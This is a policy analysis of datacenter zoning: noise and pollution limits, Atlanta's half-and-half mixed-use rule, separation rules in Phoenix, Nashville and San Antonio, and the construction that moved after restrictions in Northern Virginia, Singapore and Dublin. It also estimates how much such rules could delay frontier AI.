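*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), an engineering review, lists noise, traffic, pollution and changes to the landscape among the burdens on nearby communities. Fortune (2026) reports more air pollution and noise for nearby residents. Britschgi considers the environmental and neighborhood effects vastly overstated and thinks cities were right to regulate datacenters like offices or television studios. Both views can be right, because a small server hall inside an office tower affects the people around it much less than a gigawatt campus does.

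The noise comes mainly from the outdoor chillers and their fans, which run day and night. Noise limits use decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. If one chiller produces a level L₁ at some distance, n identical chillers in the same place produce

Lₙ = L₁ + 10 log₁₀ n.

A hundred chillers are therefore 20 dB louder than one. In open air, sound from a small source gets about 6 dB quieter with each doubling of distance, so a listener has to be ten times as far from the hundred chillers to hear the same level as from one. More generally, the distance at which the campus meets a given noise limit grows with the square root of the number of chillers, and the area of land within that distance grows in proportion to the number.

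If one quiet chiller just meets a residential night-time noise limit at 100 feet, 25 of them would have to be 500 feet away, the separation from homes that Tempe, Arizona, requires. About 700 would have to be half a mile away, the minimum that the AI Now Institute recommends. A gigawatt campus with air-cooled chillers might use several hundred. The formula is crude, since chillers stand in long rows and walls block some sound. Companies can also buy slower fans or put up barriers. But it shows why a standards rule would hardly constrain a small datacenter, while a very large one would need either expensive soundproofing or a great deal of empty land, which Abilene already has.

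Decibel readings can also understate low-frequency noise. Most noise limits use a weighting that discounts low frequencies because people hear them less well, but a low hum travels far and passes easily through walls. Neighbors for More Neighbors, a housing group in Minneapolis, asked how the city's rules would account for this hum. In Aurora, Illinois, residents of the Palomino Springs neighborhood complained about noise from a nearby datacenter, and the city has since adopted stricter rules. The Daily Herald reports that Aurora's zoning administrator saw few places left where anyone could build a datacenter without demolishing something first. A rule that sets standards could therefore work much like a ban in a crowded suburb but have little effect in open country.

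Backup generators are also noisy, and their exhaust is a bigger problem than their noise. The plans for one datacenter in Project Rainier, which serves Anthropic, include 238 emergency diesel engines, according to Epoch AI. If staff tested each engine separately for half an hour a month, one would be running for about four hours a day. In a long power cut, all of them might run at once. Federal law imposes heavy permitting requirements on any facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the generators for a gigawatt campus could emit that much within hours.

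On-site gas plants run far more often than emergency generators. If a residential air standard ruled out these plants, companies that rely on them would have to wait for the grid connection they had hoped to avoid. The wait might delay some projects longer than the zoning process would. The standard would have less effect on campuses such as the one in Saline Township, which will take all its power from the local utility.

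Datacenters also contain large batteries that carry the load during a power cut until the generators start. Some campuses are adding much bigger ones to store energy. Lithium-ion batteries can catch fire, and the fires are hard to put out. In September 2025, a battery fire in a government datacenter in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down hundreds of public services. American fire codes commonly require tests and spacing between batteries, and they limit how much energy a building with other uses may store in one area. Engineers can meet these requirements most easily by putting the batteries in a separate building or outdoors, which works against a rule that homes and servers must share a building. A city also can't always write its own rules on such equipment. In Minnesota, for example, the state building code controls building components and systems, according to the City of Minneapolis.

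A large campus also needs its own substations to lower the voltage of the transmission lines to what the buildings can use. Epoch AI includes the substations beside Colossus 1 in its measurement of the site. Campus substations are bigger than the ones people live near in many cities, and the lines that feed them need wide strips of land without houses.

Waste heat is the one thing that residents might want from a datacenter. Nearly all the electricity that servers use becomes heat, which water can carry through pipes to radiators, though it often takes a heat pump to make the water hot enough. Meta's datacenter in Odense, Denmark, supplies heat to the city this way. But the homes in a mixed-use project could use only a small fraction of the heat. If 3,900 homes each needed 5 kilowatts on a cold day, they would take about 20 MW, less than 2% of what a 1.2 GW campus gives off. The rest would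 have to go to a city-wide heating network, which few American cities have, or through the same noisy chillers as before.

### The arithmetic for Abilene

Stargate Abilene gives a fairly good idea of what a project rule would cost. Its eight main buildings total 3.88 million square feet, or 4 million according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts the projected cost of the campus at $31.2 billion.

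If half of the total floor area must be homes and shops, the developer has to build as much of them as of datacenter. At an assumed $300 per square foot, that costs

3.88 million × $300 ≈ $1.2 billion,

or 3.7% of the cost of the campus. For a $40 billion campus the share would be 3%. The money would produce about 3,900 homes of 1,000 square feet each if the developer built no shops. Four-story buildings would cover some 22 acres, a small part of the 875-acre site, so the developer could put them at the far edge. The developer could also rent or sell them, and the net cost would then be well below $1.2 billion.

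A city could demand a larger share. If homes and shops make up a fraction h of the floor area, the developer must build h/(1 − h) square feet of them for each square foot of datacenter. The last column below assumes that a company keeps its total budget fixed and so buys less computing power. It shows how long the company would take to make up the difference if its compute grows 2.5-fold a year:

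| Homes and shops | Added floor area (million sq ft) | Added cost | Share of campus cost | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 | $1.2 billion | 3.7% | 15 days |
| 75% | 11.6 | $3.5 billion | 11% | 6 weeks |
| 90% | 35 | $10.5 billion | 34% | 4 months |
| 95% | 74 | $22 billion | 71% | 7 months |

These figures overstate the rule's cost to the developer because they assume that the homes bring in no money. Even so, the cost becomes serious only at shares that no council is likely to choose. The 95% version would need about 74,000 homes, more than Abilene has. A lack of residents would limit the developer long before a lack of money did, so it would have to build a smaller datacenter.

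A year's delay is much more damaging. OpenAI does not publish what the campus earns, but it must at least earn back what it cost to build. Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware makes up about 68% of a datacenter's cost ($30 billion of every $44 billion). For Abilene that is $21 billion of hardware and $10 billion of everything else. If the hardware lasts five years and the rest lasts twenty, the campus must bring in about $4.8 billion a year to break even, not counting electricity. Losing that revenue for a year would cost four times as much as the homes.

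The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a company that hears about the delay early can put off buying the chips and lose only the profit it would have made. If it expected a profit equal to a quarter of those costs, a year's delay would cost it $1.2 billion, the same as the homes. The delay is most expensive when it comes after the company has paid for the equipment, which then loses value in a warehouse.

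For anyone who wants to slow AI, though, the delay matters, not the company's losses. Half-and-half housing would set its computing power back by about two weeks, far less than a year's wait for permits would. At the pace that Epoch AI reports, the single-site record for compute grows about 3.3-fold in a year, so a campus that would have equaled the record on its opening day would have less than a third of it if it opened a year late with the same chips. A refusal would be worse still for the company if it could find no other site with enough power. The forum commenter was therefore right that companies would pay, but a rule could still slow them, mainly through hearings, lawsuits and refused permits rather than the homes themselves.

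A council could use the housing requirement to delay a datacenter by forbidding the company to switch on the servers until the homes are finished. But apartment buildings take roughly as long to build as a datacenter campus, so a developer that started both at once would lose little time. If the homes also had to be occupied, the delay would depend on how many people wanted to live beside a datacenter.

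### Advantages and drawbacks in practice

A mixed-use rule is attractive mainly because local governments could adopt one on their own. Councils already have the power to regulate land use, although courts or higher governments may limit how they use it. Kansas City's council passed its new restrictions unanimously. A national law against superintelligence would have to pass Congress, and an agreement with China would need the consent of both governments.

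A zoning rule also avoids having to define dangerous AI, a weak point of the bill by Sanders and Casar. A planner can measure floor area, noise and electrical power. But the council still has to define a datacenter. San Francisco and Oakland used different definitions when they paused approvals in October 2026, according to Legal 500's *Pause Or Playbook?* (2026). Both exempted server rooms that only support another use of the building, so a hospital or a bank can keep its own computers.

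That exemption doesn't help the many companies that rent their computing from cloud providers. Asterisk estimates that AI made up only about a quarter of datacenter workloads in 2025, with the rest including video streaming, online shopping and banking. A rule that covers every datacenter would therefore mostly affect services that have nothing to do with superintelligence. A minimum size would spare many of these services. San Jose's draft standards, for example, apply only at 20 MW or more. But a higher threshold is also easier for AI companies to stay below. With a threshold of 100 MW, a company could in principle replace a 1.2 GW campus with thirteen sites of just over 90 MW each.

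Splitting up a campus would require more approvals and make training less reliable, but it would let the company use spare power in places that can't support a full gigawatt. It would also make it harder to carry out the inspections in Plan A and in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A carelessly drafted rule could make splitting even easier. Kansas City puts projects of 500,000 square feet or more in a separate category of large industrial uses. If a city with such a rule counted buildings one at a time, each of Abilene's buildings would fall just under the threshold.

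Some supporters would like the rule for the homes it would produce, which would number in the thousands in a half-and-half version of Abilene. Neighbors for More Neighbors cautiously backed an earlier Minneapolis draft, which already required existing buildings and another primary use, partly because it would stop datacenters from competing with homes for space. City staff in Phoenix similarly wrote that datacenters in walkable areas create few jobs and take up land that people could use for employment and housing, according to Axios' *Phoenix City Council to consider zoning policy for data centers* (2025). But they wanted to direct datacenters away from mixed-use areas altogether. A mixed-use rule also yields homes only when companies build datacenters, so a council can't count on it for both housing and a large slowdown of AI.

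People who moved into homes on datacenter sites would live with the noise and exhaust, which is why most campaigners against datacenters ask for the opposite of a mixed-use rule. The AI Now Institute would keep datacenters in heavy industrial zones and prohibit them where people live and shop. It admits that separation doesn't protect everyone, because industrial zones are often next to Black neighborhoods and other marginalized communities. Putting new homes beside datacenters wouldn't help those residents either. Rents there would probably be low because of the noise and exhaust, and the tenants would most likely be people with little choice. A standards rule would make datacenters quieter and cleaner without requiring anyone to live next to them.

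The rule could also move construction rather than reduce it. Justin Murray, an architect whose firm designs datacenters, warned Kansas City that restrictions wouldn't reduce demand and that developers would take their jobs and taxes elsewhere. He has an interest in saying so, and the Saline Township settlement suggests that many developers would rather fight for a site that already has power than leave.

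### Which aim the rule would serve

Requiring datacenters to share their sites with homes and shops would at best delay superintelligence somewhat, even though a zoning rule normally stays in force until a council changes it. The rule doesn't affect the chips already running or the research that makes them more productive, and a company that waits longer for its permits still gets its campus. People who favor a permanent ban could use the delay to campaign for one, but they would need other laws to prevent superintelligence from being built.

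The rule also fits plans for a deliberate delay rather badly, since a council can't time it for the late pause that Bostrom wants, and Plan A doesn't depend on scarce computing power. It best suits someone who values any extra months before superintelligence and doesn't much mind when they come.

The rule also includes no conditions for ending it, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence at least sets some. A council might repeal a mixed-use rule because the city needs tax revenue, or keep it after every danger it was meant to reduce has passed. The council could add an expiry date, but its planning staff can't judge whether a new AI system is safe, so it would have to guess the date or wait for a national government to decide. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) makes a similar objection, calling blocking datacenters "a tempting shortcut" because it gives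 people no more say over how companies develop AI.

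## Atlanta's mixed-use rule and cities that forbid the mix

Atlanta already requires some datacenter projects to include other uses. The rule covers only the Upper Westside, where apartments and shops are replacing old warehouses and factories. Elsewhere in the city, Atlanta has since begun trying to keep datacenters out of the places where people live and shop, as have Phoenix, Nashville and San Antonio.

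### The half-and-half rule

The Atlanta council adopted the rule in April 2023 as part of an overlay district. The City of Atlanta's *Upper Westside Overlay District* (2023) limits datacenters to 50% of a project's total floor area. The city won't issue an occupancy permit for the datacenter until other permitted uses with at least as much floor area have received theirs. The developer must also put "active uses," which exclude datacenters, within 60 feet of any façade along a public street.

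Atlanta's mixed-use rule is close to the project rule, but the other uses don't have to be homes. Offices or shops also count where the underlying zoning permits them. Existing floor space counts toward the total, so a developer who joined a datacenter to an occupied building under one development plan might have little else to build. An occupancy permit shows only that people may use a building, so the half that isn't a datacenter could stand empty.

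The ordinance's stated purpose is to balance new homes, shops and offices with existing industry. It has nothing to do with slowing AI. It limits commercial self-storage even more strictly than datacenters, to 25% of floor area, with the same condition about occupancy permits. The city apparently grouped the two uses because both take up large buildings but bring very few people to them.

### One developer's attempt

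The clearest test of the rule is a 17-acre property at 1611 Ellsworth Industrial Boulevard. Its owner, the New York developer Young Woo, bought it for about $1 million in 1996. In 2019 he announced 200,000 square feet of shops, restaurants and offices there, but work never began. According to Bisnow's *Youngwoo Files New BeltLine Development Plan, Still Hopes To Build Data Center*, his firm applied on August 30, 2024 to build an 800,000-square-foot mixed-use development. Woo wanted half of that to be a datacenter, the most the overlay allows.

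City planners approved the datacenter with conditions in November 2025, Urbanize Atlanta reports. The plan is to convert an old warehouse and put a substation and unrelated uses on the rest of the site. By spring 2026 nobody had applied to build those other uses. Elizabeth Hollister, who directs the area's improvement district, said the owner could now seek a building permit for the datacenter but couldn't open it until the other half was ready. Nobody appears to have built anything so far.

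Financing may be the main obstacle. Woo told Bisnow that since interest rates rose, he had found it difficult to get lenders to finance anything except datacenters. If so, the rule makes a datacenter depend on space that lenders are reluctant to finance. That space would also add a larger share to the budget of a landlord like Woo than to an AI company's. Two other Atlanta datacenter projects, described below, cost roughly $1,200 and $1,800 per square foot without the tenants' servers. At those prices, Woo's datacenter would cost about $490 million to $710 million. Another 400,000 square feet for other uses, at $300 per square foot, would add $120 million, or 17% to 24%. At Abilene, the same half-and-half split would add under 4%, because most of that budget goes on chips. But other developers have filed plans for more than 800 homes next door to Woo's site, so lenders can't have stopped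 financing housing altogether.

Woo's datacenter would be small for frontier AI in any case. Bisnow's *Developer Plans To Complete Tilford Yard Complex With 218K SF Data Center* reports that Edged Energy has finished and fully leased out two datacenters with 127 MW of power at Tilford Yard, also on Atlanta's Westside. Together they have about 659,000 square feet. At the same power per square foot, Woo's would have 77 MW, about a tenth of Abilene's capacity. It is unclear whether the half-and-half rule applied to Edged's campus, so the campus doesn't show that anyone has completed a project under the rule.

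### The ban near transit and the Beltline

On September 3, 2024, four days after Woo's firm applied, the Atlanta City Council (2024) prohibited datacenters within half a mile (2,640 feet) of a high-capacity transit stop, an area of about 500 acres per stop. It also prohibited them throughout the zoning district around the Beltline, a 22-mile loop of trails. A city zoning official told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the ban would not affect applications filed before the vote. A developer who applied for the Ellsworth site a week after Woo's firm did could not have built a datacenter there, with or without shops.

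Jason Dozier, the councilman who sponsored the ban, argued that every datacenter displaces an apartment building, office or restaurant (Axios, *Ordinance would allow data centers in Adair Park, Historic West End*). In 2025 the council barred datacenters from several more neighborhoods and required additional permits everywhere else (Hansen 2026, *Atlanta banned data centers in most of the city*). New projects on the Upper Westside therefore have to meet the half-and-half rule on land the later bans left open, and no other developer is known to have tried to do so.

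Sources conflict on whether Atlanta allows datacenters in its industrial mixed-use district, I-Mix. The AI Now Institute's *Siting* praises the city for amending its code to exclude them. The American Planning Association's *Atlanta, GA, Code of Ordinances* lists them as permitted there and in a district that mixes homes and businesses. The association's summary may predate the amendment, in which case Atlanta allowed datacenters in I-Mix and later excluded them.

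### Digital Realty's exception

Digital Realty, a Texas company, wants to get the first exemption from the ban. It proposes a $500 million, 30 MW datacenter of 282,000 square feet on the site of a former printing plant in Adair Park, southwest of downtown, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). The site is 250 feet from a train station. The company would add about 35,000 square feet of shops, or 11% of the combined floor area. The Upper Westside rule would require eight times as much.

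The company wants a city site for the unusual reason that the datacenter would extend its downtown "carrier hotels," buildings where different companies' networks connect. These have to be close together. Training a frontier model does not require this proximity, so a rule that pushed datacenters into mixed-use areas would suit this sort of project fairly well but would hardly suit a training campus.

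A first attempt at an exemption failed after Mayor Andre Dickens asked the council to vote against it (WABE, *Atlanta City Council keeps ban on data centers near MARTA stations, Beltline*). Councilman Antonio Lewis revived the idea in late 2025. In April 2026 residents voted 105–87 against it. The land use chair for Adair Park told residents that mixed-use development would suit the site better (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Data center pitch highlights divide in changing SW Atlanta neighborhoods*, 2026). Planning staff recommended approval in July, but the city's Zoning Review Board recommended refusal. A council committee then voted 6–1 to shelve the proposal at the request of the company, which intends to bring it back. In August several council members proposed a task force that could lead to further restrictions (Abusaid, *Amid data center pushback, Atlanta council debates new task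 force*, 2026).

The dispute is partly about whether anyone would build homes there. A lawyer for the site's owner said no one had made a realistic housing proposal in more than a decade. One supporter told the board that nothing had changed in 40 years. Digital Realty estimates that cleaning the soil to commercial standards would cost $20 million, and residential standards would cost more. Horgan (2026), arguing for the opponents in *Atlanta limited data center zoning for a reason*, says cleanup would cost about $12 million and that a developer has already turned an old battery factory nearby into apartments. He also warns that the proposed legislation would allow up to 350,000 square feet and 100 MW, well above what the company describes. Whichever estimate is right, a rule requiring homes on old industrial land would often add cleanup costs to the price of building them.

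### Cities that keep datacenters apart

Phoenix adopted its restrictions in 2025. The proposal sent to the council limited datacenters to industrial and some commercial areas, and required them to have a permit and be at least half a mile from major transit stops, according to Axios. City staff complained that datacenters take up land that could go to homes and jobs, and make stretches of street "inactive." Phoenix chose distance to deal with inactive streets, a problem that Atlanta's overlay tries to solve with shops along the street.

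The Phoenix rules are in force, but landowners are challenging them. Arizona voters passed a law in 2006 that makes governments pay owners when a new land-use rule lowers their property's value. By March 2026 at least 11 owners had filed claims, and the city was negotiating with them, according to ABC15's *Phoenix negotiates with developers after data center zoning rules trigger claims*. One developer wants more than $54 million, partly because it would have to buy better cooling equipment and soundproofing. A judge set a hearing for November 17 on whether the city needs the rules to protect public health, KJZZ's *Court* (2026) reports.

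Some of Phoenix's residents will soon live beside a large datacenter anyway. Menlo Digital is building five datacenters on 38 acres of an office park next to three neighborhoods. They should draw 257 MW at peak and could open in 2027, according to KJZZ's *Attorney plans to sue Phoenix over a controversial data center project* (2026). Neighbors say that the construction wakes them at night and that the city gave them too little say. Their lawyer has demanded $11 million and wants a new zoning hearing. The project would draw nearly 7 MW an acre, several times the figure for Abilene, which suggests that crowded surroundings alone will not keep datacenters small.

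In Nashville, Councilmember Rollin Horton looked for the city's rules on datacenters and found none. According to Nashville Scene, his bill would allow datacenters between 20,000 and 499,000 square feet only in industrial districts, not in residential or mixed-use ones. The largest of these would also need a special exception and a public hearing. The bill would forbid anything above 500,000 square feet. Horton wanted rules in place before Nashville had the kind of pollution that people in Memphis blame on xAI's datacenter.

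In the summer of 2026, the council unanimously passed an amended version that bans the largest datacenters, and it paused new permits through December, according to NewsChannel 5's *Data center rules, rejected MOU*. The pause is now ending, and community groups want the council to extend it. A developer, DC Blox, disputes that the new rules apply to the datacenter it had already planned beside the Nashville Zoo, as NewsChannel 5's *Nashville data center moratorium ends as Metro Council advances new regulation* reports. The zoo's board had unanimously rejected a compromise that would have cut the project to 69,000 square feet. Nashville's size limit restricts frontier AI more than Atlanta's mixing rule does. If the city counts a campus as a whole, the limit would rule out one as large as Abilene's, which covers 3.88 million square feet, however much housing the developer added.

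San Antonio's council followed on October 29, 2026, voting 9–2 to allow datacenters only in commercial or industrial zones and to decide on each one individually, according to Texas Public Radio's *San Antonio leaders will now have to OK every new data center* (2026). City staff had recommended by-right approval in those zones. The mayor also wanted fixed standards, including 1,000-foot setbacks, but lost that vote 6–5. Supporters of the final rule said it would let residents raise any concern about a nearby project.

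### Separation as national advice

The AI Now Institute would go further than any of these cities. It would confine datacenters to heavy industrial zones and keep them off farmland and out of light industrial areas that allow offices or homes. It suggests refusing all variances and special permits for datacenters, and advises councils to present a ban in mixed-use zones as a health measure that saves land for housing, grocery stores and lasting jobs. Where a council can't avoid allowing datacenters in mixed-use industrial areas, the institute recommends at least applying stricter rules there. The institute is an advocacy group and its advice isn't binding, but the new rules in Phoenix and Nashville follow much of it.

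U.S. Representative Ro Khanna of California introduced a resolution on August 6, 2026 that he calls a "Data Center Bill of Rights." According to MeriTalk, it would keep datacenters out of residential areas and at least 2,500 feet from any home, school, daycare, hospital or nursing home. It also affirms that communities may refuse a datacenter. Khanna cites electricity bills, water supplies, pollution and people's right to decide what gets built near them. The resolution has apparently not advanced since.

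A rule that forced datacenters into mixed-use areas would conflict with nearly all of this. The opponents in Adair Park want homes and shops on the site instead of a datacenter, and even 30 MW was too much for most of those who voted. People who want to slow AI would be asking their most useful local allies to accept the kind of project those allies are fighting. Some advocates of slowing AI might not mind, since angry neighbors produce refusals and delays. But the neighbors sometimes lose, as they have so far in Phoenix, and then have to live near the datacenter.

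Separation rules are much more popular, but they do less to slow frontier AI. They mostly close off land that the builders of the largest campuses never wanted. Only restrictions on farmland and open country, or size limits like Nashville's, affect the sites those companies prefer.

### If both kinds of rule applied

A mixing rule and a separation rule could together ban datacenters, depending on their wording. If one law allowed datacenters only in mixed-use districts and another prohibited them there, no site would qualify. Under the limits in Horton's original bill, only datacenters smaller than 20,000 square feet might still be allowed.

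A rule that every project include homes is harder to combine with Khanna's 2,500 feet, but a large enough site could satisfy both. If officials measured from the server building to the nearest home, a square site would need at least 72 acres for its opposite corners to be 2,500 feet apart. Woo's 17 acres and Digital Realty's 12 would be far too small. Abilene's 875 acres would make a square about 6,200 feet on each side, with room for homes at one edge and servers at the other. The two rules would then ban datacenters in cities but could still allow the campuses that matter most to frontier AI. If officials measured from the edge of the site instead, any home on it would break Khanna's rule, so the two rules together would ban all datacenters.

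Atlanta's version would be easier to reconcile with a rule separating datacenters from homes, because offices can make up the other half of the mix. A developer could comply with both by putting servers and offices together in an industrial district, half a mile from the nearest house. Residential limits on noise and exhaust wouldn't conflict with separation, since distance makes them easier to meet. A council that wanted a ban would do better to prohibit datacenters openly than to pass two contradictory rules, because a company with enough land and good lawyers would look for wording that lets it satisfy both.

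## Where datacenters went after Northern Virginia, Singapore and Ireland restricted them

A local restriction slows AI only if the datacenters it blocks don't open elsewhere. Northern Virginia, Singapore and Dublin were all major datacenter hubs before they restricted new sites, so they give some idea of how much construction would move. Capacity in each place kept growing for years after the restrictions because companies finished what they already had permission to build. Some later projects went elsewhere, but cheaper land and power would have attracted many of them anyway.

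### Northern Virginia

Loudoun County, which has more than 250 datacenters, took away their by-right status on March 18, 2025. A new datacenter now needs hearings before both the planning commission and the county board (McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*). But the board exempted many applications already filed. At that time 46 million square feet of datacenters were under construction or had building permits, according to Data Center Dynamics. In 2026 two supervisors tried to end the exemption for 23 unbuilt datacenters, but the board put off the vote for fear of lawsuits (FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*).

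On November 17, 2026, the board stopped deciding most datacenter and substation applications while it reviews its rules. The pause will last ten months, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*. Business News This Week's *Northern Virginia's Data Centre Boom Faces Power and Planning Challenges* (2026) says it could last up to twelve months and affect 33 applications. The pause does not cover projects that staff can approve without a vote, or land in the county's Route 28 tax district.

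Two companies are suing Loudoun County for a total of $344 million over earlier refusals, FOX 5 DC's *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications* reports. One of them is allowed to build datacenters by right but says it can't run them without a substation that the board refused. If the courts uphold the refusal, a county could stop some datacenters by refusing them substations, even where zoning allows the datacenters themselves.

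In neighboring Prince William County, opponents defeated the Digital Gateway, which would have been the largest datacenter campus in the world. It would have put 37 datacenters with 22 million square feet of floor space on about 2,100 acres beside the Manassas battlefield. A smaller campus planned in Powhatan County, Virginia, would fit 300 MW into 1.525 million square feet. At the same power per square foot, the Digital Gateway would have drawn about 4.3 GW, more than three times the IT power of Colossus 2.

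The county board approved the rezonings 4–3 in December 2023, after a 27-hour hearing. Homeowners and a battlefield preservation group sued. Potomac Local's *Digital Gateway Projects Halted* (2026) reports that the county mishandled public notice. The clerk did not confirm a newspaper advertisement, so it never ran, and residents could not read the proposed ordinances until two of the replacement advertisements had appeared. A judge voided the rezonings in August 2025, and the Virginia Court of Appeals agreed on March 31, 2026.

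The county and one developer, Compass, gave up in April (InsideNoVa, *Developers drop appeal of zoning decision on Digital Gateway project*, 2026). The other developer, QTS, dropped the last appeal on July 2 (Soisson, *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center*, 2026). The county's 2022 plan for the area still stands (All Virginia News, *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future*, 2026), so a developer could in principle try again. But the board has become much less welcoming. Five days after QTS withdrew, it unanimously rejected plans for another campus of nearly 2,000 acres (WTOP News, *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*, 2026).

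The property firm CBRE counts capacity in the region every six months. GlobeSt (2025) gives its figures for mid-2025, a few months after Loudoun's vote, and Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026) gives those for a year later:

| | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia, existing | 3,480 MW | 4,497 MW | +29% |
| Northern Virginia, under construction | 2,078 MW | 2,420 MW | +16% |
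| Atlanta, existing | 1,279 MW | 1,803 MW | +41% |
| Atlanta, under construction | 1,892 MW | 2,882 MW | +52% |

JLL, another property firm, counted more capacity but found similar growth. Its *North America Data Center Report* (2025) put Northern Virginia at 5,574 MW, and *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026) put it at nearly 7,000 MW a year later.

Northern Virginia added about a gigawatt in the year after Loudoun tightened its rule, almost twice as much as Atlanta. Atlanta overtook it in construction, but Atlanta's boom had begun before the rule. Atlanta's capacity had roughly quadrupled in the year to mid-2025, and CBRE found that tenants took up more new capacity there in 2024 than in any other big market. CBRE's head of datacenter research credits tax incentives, cheap land and power, and good fiber connections, according to WVTF's *As Virginia's data center buildout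 shifts, Georgia takes the lead in construction* (2026).

CBRE names permitting, along with land and power, as a reason for Northern Virginia's slower growth, so the new rules probably pushed some construction away, but it is too early to measure how much. A datacenter that opened by mid-2026 usually had its approval before the rule changed, and the effect of the November pause won't appear in capacity figures for a year or more. QTS has major projects in Arizona and Compass has leased a campus near Chicago to Microsoft, but nobody has shown that either replaces what the companies lost at the Digital Gateway in Virginia.

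### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new datacenters in 2019 because they needed so much land and electricity. Datacenters used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020. The government said in January 2022 that it would end the pause, and that July it invited applications for a pilot of only about 60 MW. It required a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or less, which meant that cooling and other overheads could add at most 30% to the power the computers used. Applicants also had to explain how their datacenter would help Singapore's economy. In 2023 the government chose four proposals totaling about 80 MW, and the next year it promised at least 300 MW more.

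Capacity in Singapore grew despite the pause because companies kept opening datacenters they had permission for. Estimates from around the end of the pause put it near 1 GW, and the government counted more than 1.4 GW in 2024, although the figures may not cover the same buildings.

Datacenter capacity grew much faster in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Johor had around 10 MW in 2021. By 2024 it had a few hundred megawatts running, and well over 1 GW counting sites that were planned or under construction. Cushman & Wakefield (2026) ranked Johor fifth among the world's primary datacenter markets, behind Dallas, Atlanta, Virginia and Columbus.

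Singapore's pause almost certainly helped Johor get started. The Chinese operator GDS bought land there in 2021, when customers couldn't get new space in Singapore. A datacenter in Johor can serve Singapore with a delay of only a millisecond or two. But the pause explains only part of the boom. Singapore had approved roughly 770 MW on state industrial land over about five years, or about 150 MW a year. At that rate, a three-year pause kept out about 460 MW, a fraction of what companies planned in Johor. Most of Johor's growth also came after Singapore reopened. By then companies everywhere wanted AI datacenters, and Johor had cheaper land and power and a government eager for investment. Chinese companies also rented space there to use American chips they couldn't buy at home.

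The region may have ended up with more capacity than it would have had without the pause, because the overflow gave Johor, a cheaper location, its first large customers. In late 2025, Johor itself stopped approving the types of datacenter that use the most water.

### Dublin's electricity grid

Ireland limited datacenters through grid connections instead of zoning. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid operators to judge each new datacenter by its location, whether it could generate its own power, and whether it could cut its use when supplies were short. EirGrid, the transmission operator, then indicated that it would not connect new datacenters around Dublin until about 2028. Companies that already had connection agreements kept them.

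Ireland's regulator revised the policy in December 2025. A large new datacenter can now get a connection if it provides generators or batteries, on the site or nearby, that match its demand. It must also get 80% of its yearly electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland, though it has some years to reach that share. These requirements make a datacenter more expensive, but a rich company can meet them, whereas it could not comply with the old policy.

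Datacenters in Ireland used about 4,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2021 and about 7,000 in 2024, according to the national statistics office. Their average draw rose from around 460 MW to 790 MW, and their share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% to 22%. Growth in their consumption slowed each year, from 31% to 20% and then 10%. One would expect this if companies were gradually using up their old agreements, but it doesn't prove that the grid limit caused the slowdown.

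The evidence that restrictions pushed datacenters elsewhere is weaker for Ireland than for Singapore, because Ireland has no equivalent of Johor just across a border. In 2022 the press reported that Amazon and Microsoft had shelved plans in Dublin and were looking at London, Frankfurt and Madrid. The datacenter markets in all three cities have grown since, but they had plenty of demand of their own. Instead of moving, some Irish developers asked for gas connections so that they could generate power on site.

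### Microsoft in Caledonia

A case in Wisconsin is easier to follow because it involved only one company. Microsoft wanted to build on about 244 acres in the village of Caledonia but dropped the plan in October 2025 after residents objected. The company kept building its Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, the next village to the south. In January 2026, Mount Pleasant approved plans for 15 more Microsoft datacenters.

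The refusal evidently did Microsoft little harm, because it already had land, power and a friendly local government a few miles away. But Microsoft might have built the 15 datacenters in Mount Pleasant even if Caledonia had approved its project, so the Mount Pleasant approvals don't prove that all the lost capacity moved there. The same refusal would do much more harm to a company with no second site nearby.

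### How researchers count blocked projects

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, searches local news, government filings, petitions and social media for opposition to datacenters. Its report *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* defines a project as "blocked" if officials refused it or the developer withdrew it because of opposition. A project is "delayed" if opposition has upset the schedule but the developer is still seeking approval.

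That early count, for May 2024 to March 2025, was $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. More than three-quarters of the blocked amount was a single $14 billion project near Buckeye, Arizona. The developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the same area three months later. Data Center Watch treats such a proposal as a separate project, so the original stays in the blocked total even if the replacement gets built. More than half of the delayed amount was the Digital Gateway, which is now dead rather than delayed.

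Later counts are much higher. Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) cites the news site Heatmap's yearly figures for cancellations, which were 2 in 2023, 6 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Energy Central's *Local Pushback, Canceled Data Centers Surged in 2025* adds that the 25 projects totaled 4.7 GW. For 2026, the quarterly figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), and from the research firm Relae, whose count is reported by McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*:

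| Period | Counted by | Projects | Value | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | 16 | $64 billion | Canceled |

The last row leaves out delays, so it does not mean that opposition is fading. Relae counted only seven cancellations in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

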